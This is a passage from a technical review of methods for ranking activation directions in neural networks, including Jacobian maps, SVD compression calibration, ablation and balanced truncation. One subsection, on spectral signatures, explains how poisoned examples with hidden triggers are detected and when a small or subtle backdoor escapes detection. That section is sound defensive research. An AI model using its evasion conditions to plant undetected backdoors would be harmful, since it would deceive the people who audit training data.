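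Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, uses a different map, which reproduces the network's output exactly. Every nonlinear step in many current models has the form $A(x)\,x$, a matrix that depends on the input times the input itself. In normalization, $A(x)$ is division by the current root mean square. In attention, it contains the current attention weights, and in a gated MLP, the current values of the gates. Golden runs the model on a text, freezes all these factors at their current values, and computes the Jacobian of the remaining linear calculation. This "detached" Jacobian has one matrix $J_i^+$ for each input token, and the final vector is

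$$y = \sum_i J_i^+ x_i.$$

For models with up to 14 billion parameters, the two sides agreed to within a relative error of $10^{-13}$. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, applied the method to a model with 70 billion parameters at lower numerical precision.

Golden measured how many directions these matrices use with the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. A matrix with only one nonzero singular value has a stable rank of 1. Over 100 short phrases, the matrix for the first token had an average stable rank of 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. Golden concludes that a few singular vectors can approximate the whole computation.

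That conclusion needs a direct test, because stable rank depends only on how strongly the matrix amplifies each direction. A matrix with singular values of 10, 1, 1, 1 and 1 has a stable rank of 1.04, but if the input has little of the first direction, most of the output comes from the other four. The leading direction was often uninformative. Its word list for the phrase "To see" included "the", "a" and "what" in both models, and 21 of the 100 phrases showed a similar pattern of shared common words. More specific concepts tended to appear in later directions.

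In a pilot study, Golden used the matrices to steer models. He took the matrices for "The Golden Gate" at a middle layer, applied them to the words of a new prompt, and mixed the result into the model's activations. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. The paper gives one example for each of three models. All three use the full matrices, so they do not test whether the leading directions were responsible.

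The exact match holds only for the input used to compute the map. Golden warns that the detached Jacobian will be extremely different even a short distance away. Its predictions for small input changes can also be wrong, because the frozen factors would change in the real network. For example, the function $x \cdot \text{sigmoid}(x)$ has a value of 1.76 at $x = 2$. Freezing the sigmoid gives a slope of 0.88, which reproduces that value because $0.88 \times 2 = 1.76$. But increasing $x$ by 0.1 raises the true output by 0.109, while the frozen slope gives an increase of only 0.088. The ordinary derivative, 1.09, gives the correct increase, but multiplying it by 2 gives 2.18 instead of 1.76.

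With the normalized vector $(10, 1)$, the frozen map gives the first coordinate no weight, so it misses the tenfold rise in the output when that coordinate is deleted. The detached Jacobian describes how the current input adds up to the current output, so finding out what an intervention would do still requires running the network.

### Averaging the map over inputs

Researchers can average the ordinary Jacobian over many texts to get a ranking that applies to more than one input. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* averages it over a thousand prompts, and swaps along the resulting directions were effective. But an average may not resemble any of the matrices in it. Suppose the Jacobian is $\text{diag}(10, 1)$ in half of all contexts and $\text{diag}(-10, 1)$ in the other half. The average is $\text{diag}(0, 1)$, so the direction with the largest effect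 in every context has an average effect of zero because its sign changes.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, separate the influences on the average. For a unit direction $v$,

$$\|\bar J v\| = a(v)\;\rho_\tau(v)\;\rho_c(v),$$

where $a$ is the average size of the effect, $\rho_\tau$ measures how steady the effect is across later token positions, and $\rho_c$ how consistent it is across contexts. Both of the last two lie between 0 and 1. The method therefore favours directions with strong effects that work the same way everywhere. Activation variance does not appear in the formula, and Ostrow and colleagues prove that a leading direction of the average Jacobian can hold any share of the variance, however small or large.

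Variance was relevant in real models. In measurements of $a$ across four language models, principal components had surprisingly large effects compared with random directions. In Qwen3-14B, the components after the first five had about as much effect as the corresponding directions of the average Jacobian. Salfati's finding that all components had similar sensitivity in GPT-2 may therefore not hold for larger models.

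*Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports that the singular values of the average Jacobian in the middle of Gemma-2-2B fall rapidly, and infers that the remaining directions have little effect on the output. This does not follow, because a direction can have a large effect in each context but little effect in the average if its effects cancel, as in the example with alternating signs.

*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) found that a few directions dominate each layer's Jacobian and that the spectra look much the same on different inputs, which is some reassurance about single layers. The paper also compares the leading subspaces, because matrices with the same spectrum can have different leading directions. For example, $\text{diag}(10, 1)$ and $\text{diag}(1, 10)$ have identical singular values but perpendicular leading directions.

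A list of singular values also leaves out rotation. One layer may amplify a change in its input but rotate it into a direction that the next layer shrinks. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) reports that about 98% of the eigenvalues of each layer's average Jacobian come in complex pairs, which correspond to rotation. This is weak evidence of anything learned, because about 99% of the eigenvalues of a random matrix of the size used in Llama 3.1 8B would be complex.

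### Directions that matter only together

Scores for single directions also have a limit that no choice of linear map can remove. For example, two components with $h_1 = h_2 = 1$ could feed either of two readouts. The first is $\min(1, h_1 + h_2)$, which a ReLU layer can compute for positive inputs as $s - \text{ReLU}(s - 1)$ with $s = h_1 + h_2$. The second is the product $h_1 h_2$.

| | Either is enough: $\min(1, h_1 + h_2)$ | Both are needed: $h_1 h_2$ |
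|---|---|---|
| Intact output | 1 | 1 |
| Output without the first | 1 | 0 |
| Output without the second | 1 | 0 |
| Output without both | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of the two separate effects | 0 | 2 |
| Effect of removing both | 1 | 1 |

The Jacobian also misses both components with the first readout, because both derivatives are zero at this point. With the second readout, the components' separate effects add up to twice the largest possible drop in the output.

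Testing every pair would reveal such cases, but 768 directions form 294,528 pairs and about 75 million triples. Training masks for all directions at once, as in the GPT-2 experiments with singular directions, avoids that search. But because training penalizes active directions, it tends to keep one of two directions that back each other up and switch the other off, which makes the second look irrelevant.

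Language models appear to have backups. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer, another often compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which disables random units during training and would be an obvious reason to learn backups. They also found that late MLP layers tend to lower the score of the token that currently scores highest.

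That second finding suggests a different explanation for some of the apparent repair. If a late component always pushes against the current answer, ablating the source of that answer also removes the push, so the component appears to compensate for the ablation. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested this in four chat models that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53 to 57% of the total effect on the gap between the "true" and "false" logits.

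Rather than simply deleting the core's signal, they changed it in steps. A dose of $\lambda = 1$ leaves the core at its normal value, $\lambda = -1$ gives it the value from a matching statement with the opposite answer, and $\lambda = 0$ is halfway between. At each dose they measured how much later neurons and singular directions contributed to the correct verdict. Between −1 and 1, the contribution of direction $r$ was close to a straight line:

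$$E_r(\lambda) = o_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu examined 81 later directions, and 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of them, which the researchers call counterweights. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B contributed −2.1 in the intact model, but 3.9 after they reversed the core's signal strongly enough. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at doses in between fairly well, which is evidence against a backup that switches on only when something breaks.

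A score from a single ablation can miss a counterweight entirely, because a direction's importance depends on what the rest of the network is doing. If $o_r = 2$ and $\gamma_r = -2$, the direction contributes $2 - 2 = 0$ in the intact model, so ablating it changes nothing. It contributes 2 when the core is at its halfway value and 4 when the core is reversed.

The core neurons also interacted. In the models with two of them, changing both shifted the later directions more than changing either one alone. At low doses, the combined shift was larger than the sum of the two separate shifts. The researchers attribute this to one neuron still carrying part of the signal when they hold the other fixed. Normalization accounted for at most 4.5% of the apparent compensation they checked, so the rescaling that repaired the last-layer head in Pythia-160M was a minor factor here.

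They chose the 81 directions because the directions' vocabulary lists contained words for truth or falsehood, so counterweights may be less common among other directions. But on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten attention heads they could test followed the same straight-line rule, and all seven were counterweights.

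## When the inputs change

A direction that looks irrelevant can become important when the inputs change, just as a counterweight can when something else in the network changes. A PCA ranking can fail on new data because the activations vary along different directions. If two components have variances of 100 and 1 on English text but 1 and 100 on Japanese text, keeping only the first retains 99% of the variance in English and 1% in Japanese.

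The ranking can also fail because a direction that was almost always inactive becomes active. Suppose a network answers "yes" when

$$y = h_1 + 5h_2$$

is positive. The first component follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The second is 1 in one input out of 10,000 and 0 in all the others. When it is 1, it adds five standard deviations of $h_1$ to the output, so the answer is practically always "yes". The table compares the original data with new data on which $h_2$ is active half the time.

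| | Original data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Share of activation variance along $h_2$ | 0.01% | 20% |
| Share of output variance from $h_2$ | 0.25% | 86% |
| Answers that change if one deletes $h_2$ | 0.005% | 25% |

Multiplying variance by squared readout weight does not help here, because the result still depends on how often $h_2$ is active. A random sample of 1,000 original inputs has a 90% chance of containing no input that activates $h_2$. The measured variance is then zero, and the readout weight of 5 is the only sign that the direction could matter.

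### Weights alone still assume something about the inputs

An SVD of a weight matrix needs no data, but it is guaranteed to preserve a layer's output best only if the inputs are equally large in every direction, meaning that $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$ is proportional to the identity matrix.

Kalle, Ouerfelli and colleagues (2026), in *Complete-SVD*, measured how much that assumption worsens compression of Llama 2 7B. The intact model had a perplexity of 5.5 on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. After they removed 20% of the parameters in the compressed layers, perplexity was 19,438 with $\Sigma = I$ and 8.5 with a $\Sigma$ measured on real text. Removing 20% of the parameters from a square matrix by storing it as two thin ones means dropping 60% of its singular directions.

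### Compression with different calibration data

Compression methods that measure $\Sigma$ use a small calibration set, so swapping that set is a natural way to test how far a ranking carries over. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) runs PCA on the normalized activations from the calibration texts, without subtracting the mean, and deletes the smallest components. It gives each block its own rotation of the residual stream because the signals at different blocks turned out not to be aligned.

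The calibration data was either WikiText-2 or Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers. The table gives the average accuracy on five multiple-choice tests after slicing off 25%, without retraining.

| Model | Original | Sliced, WikiText-2 | Sliced, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 69.0% | 55.5% | 60.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 76.6% | 69.8% | 73.6% |
| Phi-2 | 72.2% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| OPT 6.7B | 60.7% | 54.3% | 58.0% |
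| OPT 66B | 66.2% | 65.2% | 65.3% |

Calibrating on Alpaca, the better of the two datasets, avoided about 40% of the loss in Llama 2 7B but made almost no difference in OPT 66B, where there was little loss to avoid. Ashkboos and colleagues saw a similar gap when they briefly retrained the sliced models on the two datasets, and attribute it to Alpaca's resemblance to the tests.

SVD-based methods depend on the calibration set in the same way. *FLRC*, a 2025 compression paper, used different calibration sets to test SVD-LLM, a widely used method that uses a measured $\Sigma$ to minimise the error in each layer's output. The test used SVD-LLM to remove 20% of Llama-3.2-3B. Calibrating on WikiText-2 gave a perplexity of 27 on WikiText-2 and 121 on C4, a collection of web pages. Calibrating on C4 gave 118 on WikiText-2 and 54 on C4. The intact model scored 7.8 and 11.3, respectively.

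Sampling noise is a minor problem. In *SVD-LLM V2* (2025), calibrating on different samples from WikiText-2 changed the perplexity of a compressed LLaMA-7B by at most 1%. Changing the dataset can also have a small effect. *Advancing SVD-based LLM Compression via Layer-Wise Error Model Search* (2026) reports that calibrating on general web text instead of WikiText-2 raised the accuracy of a compressed Llama 3 8B from 43.7% to 45.2%.

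Changing the dataset may mostly affect how much the smaller directions matter. Zhu, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Different Prompts, Different Ranks*, used gradients to estimate the importance of each singular direction of an attention-output matrix on WikiText-2 and on mathematics problems. The leading directions mattered on both, while the importance of the later ones depended heavily on the dataset. This gives some reason to trust the top of the ranking, although gradients only estimate the effect of deleting a direction. When compressing a model, however, the cutoff has to be further down, where the ranking is least stable. Even within WikiText-2, Zhu and colleagues found a few passages on which the compressed model's perplexity jumped while the original model's did not.

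The kind of task matters too. *Swift-SVD* (2026) compared calibration sets on seven tests of common-sense reasoning. Examples from each test worked best, a mixture of examples from all seven came close, and C4 was clearly worse. In *GA-SVD* (2026), Tang, Zeng and colleagues observed that SVD-LLM damages a model's ability to write code more than its ability to answer multiple-choice questions, so they collect their statistics on text that a compressed model generates.

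### Other languages

The worst failures come from changing the input language. In *Large Language Model Compression via the Nested Activation-Aware Decomposition*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025) compressed LLaMA-7B with SVD-LLM's method, using 256 English samples from WikiText-2, and then measured perplexity in three languages.

| Parameters removed | English (WikiText-2) | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
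| 0% | 5.7 | 5.8 | 5.4 |
| 10% | 7.1 | 14.1 | 15.9 |
| 20% | 7.9 | 48.1 | 38.3 |
| 30% | 9.5 | 688 | 813 |
| 40% | 13.7 | 20,630 | 35,974 |

At 30%, someone who tested only on WikiText-2 would see a modest loss in a model that had become useless in Chinese and Japanese. Activations for these two languages had an average cosine similarity of about 0.45 with the calibration activations, compared with 0.94 for new text from WikiText-2. But similarity is only a rough guide to how much performance will drop. C4 was one of the most similar English datasets (0.75), yet perplexity on it rose 3.5-fold, while perplexity on a set of children's stories with a similarity of 0.58 rose only 1.6-fold.

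The ordinary SVD, which uses no activations, did worse than the English-calibrated method in both languages at every level of compression. Inputs in every language are probably large in some of the same directions as English inputs. Lu and colleagues did better than either method by using 80% of the available rank for the data-based approximation and the other 20% for an ordinary SVD of what remained. At the 30% compression level, this lowered perplexity to 250 in Chinese and 205 in Japanese, and raised it only from 9.5 to 10.1 on WikiText-2.

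The collapse is not universal. With 30% removed and the original method, the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 15.8 in Chinese and 17.6 in Japanese.

Two studies of other compression methods found related problems. *English Calibration Erodes Lithuanian in Expert-Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) examines models that send each token to a few of many small networks, called experts. When experts were pruned based on English text, English comprehension hardly changed but Lithuanian comprehension fell sharply, even though pruning based on Lithuanian text would have kept mostly the same experts. Calibrating on an equal mixture of the two languages prevented most of the damage, with little loss in English comprehension. *Calibration Language Shapes Block-Influence Pruning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that English text gives late blocks lower importance scores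 than Hindi, Marathi or Tamil text does. The rankings from different languages were highly correlated but differed enough to change which blocks the method removed.

Matching the calibration text to the language of the questions is not always best, however. In the pruning and quantization experiments in *Frequency Matters* (2026), models often did better on Spanish questions after calibration on Chinese text, and on Chinese questions after calibration on Spanish text. It is therefore safer to test a compressed model on every language it will be used in.

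### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Low-variance directions can be useful precisely because they are normally quiet. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, studied a common way to detect images unlike those a classifier was trained on. If $z_i$ is an activation's component along principal component $i$, after subtracting the mean, and $\lambda_i$ is the variance of that component on the training data, the score is

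$$M = \sum_i \frac{z_i^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

Dividing by $\lambda_i$ means that a small movement along a quiet direction counts as much as a large one along a leading direction.

Their main example was a classifier with 512 activations in its last hidden layer, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A new classifier trained on the first nine principal components of these activations reached 94.1% accuracy, the same as with all 512. One trained on the other 503 components reached only 20.5%, where guessing would give 10%. The result was reversed for detecting photographs of house numbers. The 503 low-variance components scored 93.9, as high as the full set, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. When the mean of the nearest class was subtracted first, the first nine scored 88.1 and the other 503 scored 94.1.

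Part of this gap may come from the number of components. Each term of $M$ averages 1 on the training data, so the 503 low-variance components supply 98% of the typical score, and adding up many weak signals reduces noise. Comparing nine leading components with nine low-variance ones would be fairer. Still, the low-variance components clearly contain something that the leading ones lack. Detection improved when Kamoi and Kobayashi combined their score with ODIN, a method based on the classifier's confidence. In one test with a kind of image they had not used for tuning, ODIN scored 68.2, their method 74.1 and the combination 86.3.

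*ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses the same idea. It measures how much of an activation lies outside the leading components and converts that length into an extra logit for "none of the known classes". Methods like this can miss an unfamiliar input that differs from the training data only along leading directions.

These results concern detecting unfamiliar images, not what drives the classifier's decisions. The low-variance components carry little information about the class of a familiar image, but the readout weights on them may not be zero. Because these components are larger than usual on an unfamiliar image, they could affect the classifier's answer. Only ablating them on such images would show whether they do.

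### When the top direction exposes poisoned data

Unusual examples in the training data can create their own leading direction. Tran, Li and Madry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use this effect to find poisoned examples, which an attacker has given a hidden trigger and a false label. For each class, they centre the activations, compute the top singular vector, and score every example by its squared component along that vector. They delete the highest-scoring examples and retrain the network.

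The method works if the trigger moves the activations far enough. Suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the examples in a class carry the trigger, which shifts their average activation by a distance $\delta$. The shift adds a variance of $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\delta^2$ along its own direction. If clean examples hardly vary in that direction and have a variance of $\sigma^2$ along their own leading direction, the trigger takes first place when

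$$\delta > \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}}.$$

The shift has to exceed 4.6 standard deviations when 5% of the examples are poisoned, 10 when 1% are, and 100 when one in 10,000 is.

The top singular vector can therefore miss an attack that uses few examples or keeps their activations close to normal ones. Multiple triggers can also spread the signal over several directions. In a language model, massive activations could determine the top singular vector whether or not anyone has poisoned the data. To handle large natural variation, *SPECTRE* (Hayase et al., 2021) first estimates the covariance of the clean examples and uses it to rescale the activations. Like the Mahalanobis score, this measures each deviation relative to the normal spread in its direction.

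### Shortcuts

Some leading directions drive a network's decisions but help only on data like the training data. Suppose a classifier computes $y = 3s + c$, where $s$ is 1 or −1 depending on a marking on the image, and $c$ is 1 or −1 depending on a real symptom. The answer always follows $s$. If the marking agrees with the diagnosis in 99% of the training images but only 50% of the images from another hospital, accuracy falls from 99% to 50%. Ablation would correctly identify $s$ as the cause of the decisions at both hospitals, so ablation alone could not show that $s$ is an unreliable basis for diagnosis.

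*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) tries to find such shortcuts by splitting the variance of each layer among annotated concepts, such as a patient's sex or the scanner settings, and the correct outcome. Instead of PCA, it uses partial least squares, which finds directions in the activations that vary together with the concepts. When two concepts could explain the same variance, ICON credits it to the one with the stronger link. Variance that the concepts cannot explain goes in a separate category.

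In a controlled test, the researchers added the dark circular frame of a microscope lens to a growing share of the melanoma images in a skin-cancer dataset and trained ten classifiers. On a fixed set of test images, the frame's share of the variance explained by the listed concepts rose from about 0% to 43% in the final logits. The early layers of a clean classifier also represented the frame because it was visible, but later layers filtered it out, so variance in an early layer did not show that the classifier used the frame. When the researchers tested the clean classifier on images where the frame and melanoma were correlated, ICON still assigned the frame less than 1% in the last two layers, while linear probes assigned it up to 12%.

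They also examined a network that predicted binge drinking from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy, where chance is 50%. ICON indicated that the network's output depended mainly on sex. After retraining on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%. The drop supports the diagnosis, but the balanced data was a subset of the original, so having fewer examples may explain some of it.

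Rane and colleagues acknowledge that ICON is observational and recommend confirming its results with other tests. Its percentages, like any share of variance, depend on the test data. ICON can miss a shortcut that is not on the list. In a network that predicted age from brain scans, age explained about 77% of the output's variance and about 22% remained unexplained.

Sometimes a shortcut and the intended rule give the same answers on all the training data. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) uses a task in which a network has to recognise correctly nested brackets. Checking the nesting and counting the brackets of each type both give perfect answers on the training data. The two methods give different answers for `)(`, so the test data has to include such cases.

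### Ablation changes the inputs too

As Ferrando and colleagues warn, some ablations put a network into states that never occur in normal use. The three common replacements differ in how they do this. For a component with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

| Replacement | Average squared change | Does the new value occur naturally? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $\sigma^2 + \mu^2$ | Not necessarily |
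| Mean | $\sigma^2$ | Not necessarily |
| Value from another random input | $2\sigma^2$ | Yes |

Replacing a component with its mean makes the smallest change on average, but the mean can be an unnatural value. If a component is 1 for "he" and −1 for "she", its mean may be 0, which never occurs. Resampling avoids this problem, but it makes a larger change and can produce combinations of values that never occur together.

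If two components each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99, their difference normally has a standard deviation of 0.14. Replacing the first component with its mean raises this to 1, and resampling it raises it to 1.41, ten times the normal value. An intervention meant to remove one component therefore also causes large changes in a direction that normally varies little. If the readout has a large weight on the difference, most of the measured effect may come from those changes. Principal components avoid this problem because they are uncorrelated, but they can still depend on each other in other ways. Taking the replacement from an input that differs only in the property under study also helps, because the replacement is then nearly consistent with the rest of the activation.

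Intervening in several layers makes the mismatch worse. *Understanding Calibration and Truncation Error Propagation in Training-Free Low-Rank Compression for LLMs* (2026) points out that every compression step changes the signals that later steps rely on, but most methods keep using statistics from the original model. The same may apply to Salfati's keep-only test on GPT-2, which discarded components in six blocks. Each block after the first received activations that earlier cuts had altered, so some of the damage may come from accumulated errors.

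For a rare direction, the choice of test inputs matters more than the choice of replacement value. In the example with $h_2$, the mean, zero and a random resample are practically the same value. Deleting $h_2$ changes 0.005% of the answers on the original data, but 50% on inputs where it is active.

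## Decompositions that take the output into account

In the opening example, PCA ranked the two components in the wrong order, and multiplying each variance by the squared readout weight corrected the ranking. This rule requires uncorrelated components and a linear readout that acts immediately. Several methods relax these conditions by including later layers or later time steps in the matrix they decompose.

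### Two Gramians

Balanced truncation, which B. C. Moore described in 1981, is a standard way to shrink a linear system in control theory. Suppose the state follows

$$x(t+1) = A\,x(t) + B\,u(t), \qquad y(t) = C\,x(t),$$

where $u$ is the input and $y$ the output, and every mode decays. The method uses two matrices, called Gramians:

$$P = \sum_{k\ge0} A^k B B^\top (A^\top)^k, \qquad Q = \sum_{k\ge0} (A^\top)^k C^\top C A^k.$$

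The controllability Gramian $P$ measures how strongly the inputs excite each direction of the state. If the inputs are independent noise with variance 1, $P$ is the covariance matrix of the state, so PCA ranks the eigenvectors of $P$. The observability Gramian $Q$ measures how strongly each direction affects the output. For a unit vector $v$, $v^\top Q v$ is the total squared output when the state starts at $v$ and receives no further input. In the two-unit network with non-normal amplification, with unit 1 as the output, the diagonal entries of $Q$ are 1.33 for unit 1 and 238 for unit 2, which gives unit 2 its 99.4% share of the influence.

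Balanced truncation ranks directions by the Hankel singular values, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues of $PQ$. Suppose the two components of the opening example feed two separate outputs, with weights 0.01 and 3. The Gramians $P$ and $Q$ are then both diagonal, and balanced truncation ranks the two components in the opposite order from PCA.

| | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
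| Excitation (entry of $P$) | 100 | 1 |
| Observability (entry of $Q$) | 0.0001 | 9 |
| Hankel singular value | 0.1 | 3 |

These scores do not depend on the coordinates. Replacing the state $x$ with $x' = Mx$, for any invertible matrix $M$, changes the Gramians to $MPM^\top$ and $(M^{-1})^\top Q M^{-1}$. Their product becomes $M(PQ)M^{-1}$, which has the same eigenvalues as $PQ$. For example, dividing the first component by 100 changes its excitation to 0.01 and its observability to 1. PCA would now rank it second, but its Hankel value is still 0.1.

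The method also comes with a guarantee. *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models* (2025), which applies balanced truncation to models while they train, gives the bound

$$\|\mathcal{G} - \hat{\mathcal{G}}\|_\infty \le 2\sum_{i>r} \sigma_i,$$

where $\mathcal{G}$ is the original system, $\hat{\mathcal{G}}$ the one with $r$ directions left, and the left side is the largest possible ratio of the output error to the size of the input. Discarding a direction with a Hankel value of 0.1 therefore causes an error of at most 0.2 per unit of input. But the bound requires a linear system whose matrices stay the same over time.

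Moon's loading scores for feedforward networks come from the same product, built from derivatives at one input, but their $C$ includes only direct effects on the output. If $C$ also included effects that pass through later layers, multiplying a unit's entry in $B$ by its entry in $C$ would give exactly how much the slope falls when that unit is held fixed.

### Compressing the state of Mamba-2

*Hankel Singular Value Regularization for Highly Compressible State Space Models* (2025) trains models so that their Hankel values fall off quickly, then shortens each layer's state until a set share of the values' sum remains, such as 99%. The guarantee doesn't hold for Mamba-2, because its decay rates change with every token. However, all coordinates of a head's state decay at the same rate, so rotating the state doesn't disturb the recurrence.

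In *Balanced State Subspaces with Spectral Rank Allocation for Mamba-2 State Compression*, Shang, Cao and Han (2026) estimated both Gramians from 4,096 tokens of Wikipedia text by averaging $bb^\top$ over the vectors that write to the state and $cc^\top$ over the vectors that read from it. In a typical head, the leading direction held 87 to 93% of the state's squared size, depending on the model. This direction was close to the average write, so it mostly stores a running mean of the text.

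They then kept 32 of the 128 state dimensions in every layer, without retraining, and measured the rise in perplexity. Ranking by writes alone amounts to PCA on what enters the state.

| Model | Both Gramians | Writes only | Reads only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million parameters | 25.4% | 28.6% | 34.7% |
| 370 million | 20.3% | 22.5% | 60.1% |
| 780 million | 9.0% | 12.6% | 12.7% |
| 1.3 billion | 22.7% | 27.7% | 23.3% |

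Using both Gramians worked best in all four models, but the advantage over using writes alone was only two to five percentage points. In these models, unlike in the two-component example, the strongly written directions are largely the ones the output depends on. Taking the output into account could worsen performance when Shang and colleagues kept whole coordinates instead of rotated directions. In the 370-million-parameter model, choosing coordinates by energy gave a perplexity of 24.5, while choosing them by energy times readout strength gave 62.7. Keeping rotated directions gave 21.6, and the intact model scored 18.0.

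Perplexity also didn't reflect a large loss in recall, which was tested by having the models repeat a five-digit number from earlier in the text. With 32 dimensions in every layer, the models kept on average about 5% of their original accuracy. They kept 77% when the same total number of dimensions was distributed across layers according to the Hankel values. Shuffling that allocation among the layers reduced accuracy to at most 3%, so it mattered which layers got more dimensions. Three layers in each model were especially important, and they tended to have the flattest spectra. Recall depended on the smaller directions in those layers, while the leading direction in most layers carried the running mean.

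The calculation takes about seven seconds for the 1.3-billion-parameter model on one graphics card. The individual directions are less reliable than the compressed models' perplexity. With different calibration text, some directions turned by up to 90 degrees because their Hankel values were nearly equal, while the perplexity changed much less.

### Relevance instead of variance

A classifier has no natural input noise or time steps, but one can still combine an activation with the network's response to it. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues, 2022) does this for one class at a time with Principal Relevant Component Analysis (PRCA). For each image, PRCA uses the activation $a$ and a context vector $c$, which describes how the output responds to each activation. In the simplest version, $c$ is the gradient.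 The paper's main version uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the activations. If activation $a_j$ receives a share $R_j$, then $c_j = R_j/a_j$.

The relevance of a set of perpendicular directions, the columns of $U$, is $(U^\top a)^\top(U^\top c)$. PRCA finds the directions with the highest average relevance:

$$\max_U\; \mathrm{Tr}\left(U^\top\, \mathbb{E}[a c^\top]\, U\right), \qquad U^\top U = I.$$

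The solution consists of the leading eigenvectors of $\mathbb{E}[ac^\top + ca^\top]$. If $c$ were equal to $a$, this would be PCA without subtracting the mean.

In the two-component example, the single output is $y = 0.01h_1 + 3h_2$. With the gradient as $c$ and only the inputs for which the answer is "yes", the leading PRCA direction is 9 degrees from $h_2$, while PCA on the same inputs still gives $h_1$. Restricting the inputs is essential here because, over all inputs, both components average zero and the gradient is constant, so $\mathbb{E}[ac^\top]$ is zero and PRCA has no directions to rank.

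To test the method, Chormai and colleagues kept a single direction and worked out which patches of an image contributed to the output through it. They then removed patches, starting with the most relevant. A lower score means that the output fell faster, so the network had used the patches identified through that direction.

| Direction kept | VGG16 | NFNet-F0 | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 9.28 | 5.46 | 4.81 |
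| First principal component | 7.92 | 6.64 | 3.89 |
| First PRCA component | 5.36 | 3.84 | 3.80 |
| All directions | 5.97 | 3.75 | 3.60 |

PRCA did much better than PCA in two of the networks. In NFNet-F0, the first principal component was worse than a random direction. The difference in ResNet18 was well within the error of up to 0.42. These interventions change the image rather than the activation, so they show that the direction points to the right patches, but not what would happen if one ablated the direction itself.

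PRCA needs several hundred images per class, a backward pass for each image, and one eigendecomposition per class. Its ranking can only be as good as the attribution method used to compute $c$. Because the ranking measures average support for a class, a direction that supports the class on half the images and opposes it equally on the other half scores zero.

### Do trained weights already contain this ranking?

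Squaring the response before averaging prevents such cancellation. The average gradient outer product of a network $f$ with one output is

$$G_f = \frac1n\sum_i \nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top.$$

For a unit vector $v$, $v^\top G_f v$ is the average squared derivative along $v$, so the leading eigenvector is the direction in which small changes to the input affect the output most. With several outputs, the matrix to use is the average of $J^\top J$. In the example where the Jacobian is $\mathrm{diag}(10,1)$ in half of all contexts and $\mathrm{diag}(-10,1)$ in the rest, this average is $\mathrm{diag}(100,1)$, while the average Jacobian is $\mathrm{diag}(0,1)$ and loses the first direction. But the matrix measures only sensitivity, so it has the same weakness as a ranking by readout weight alone.

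In 2024, Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed that training writes this matrix into the weights. Their Neural Feature Ansatz states that for a layer with weights $W$,

$$W^\top W \propto (G_f)^\alpha$$

for some positive power $\alpha$, where the gradients are with respect to the layer's input. The eigenvectors of $W^\top W$ are the input singular vectors of $W$, and its eigenvalues are the squared singular values. If the claim were true in general, an SVD of the weights would rank directions by their effect on the output, with no need for data.

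For networks without nonlinear functions, Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, proved it for the first layer. Their first theorem assumes an idealised form of gradient descent and starting weights that are balanced, meaning that $W_l W_l^\top = W_{l+1}^\top W_{l+1}$ for neighbouring layers. Training preserves this balance. With two layers, the Jacobian is $W_2W_1$, so

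$$G_f = W_1^\top W_2^\top W_2 W_1 = W_1^\top (W_1W_1^\top) W_1 = (W_1^\top W_1)^2.$$

With $L$ layers, the exponent is $L$, so in a three-layer network, directions with singular values of 2 and 1 in the first layer have sensitivities of 8 and 1 in the whole network. If the weights start out unbalanced, weight decay gradually balances them.

A ReLU layer is enough to break the relation. Tansley and colleagues use the function $\text{ReLU}(x_1) + \text{ReLU}(x_2)$, with inputs spread evenly over the four quadrants. One can write it as a network whose first weight matrix is the identity, so the SVD treats every direction alike. But the gradient outer product is

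$$G_f = \frac14\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

which has the eigenvalue 3/4 along $(1,1)$ and 1/4 along $(1,-1)$. No power of this matrix is proportional to the identity.

A high correlation between the two matrices is not strong evidence for the claim either. In one five-layer linear network, their cosine similarity was already 0.915 before training and rose to 1.000 afterwards.

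Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, derived a different formula that must hold whenever training with weight decay has fully converged:

$$W^\top W = -\frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_i (\nabla_h \ell_i)\, h_i^\top.$$

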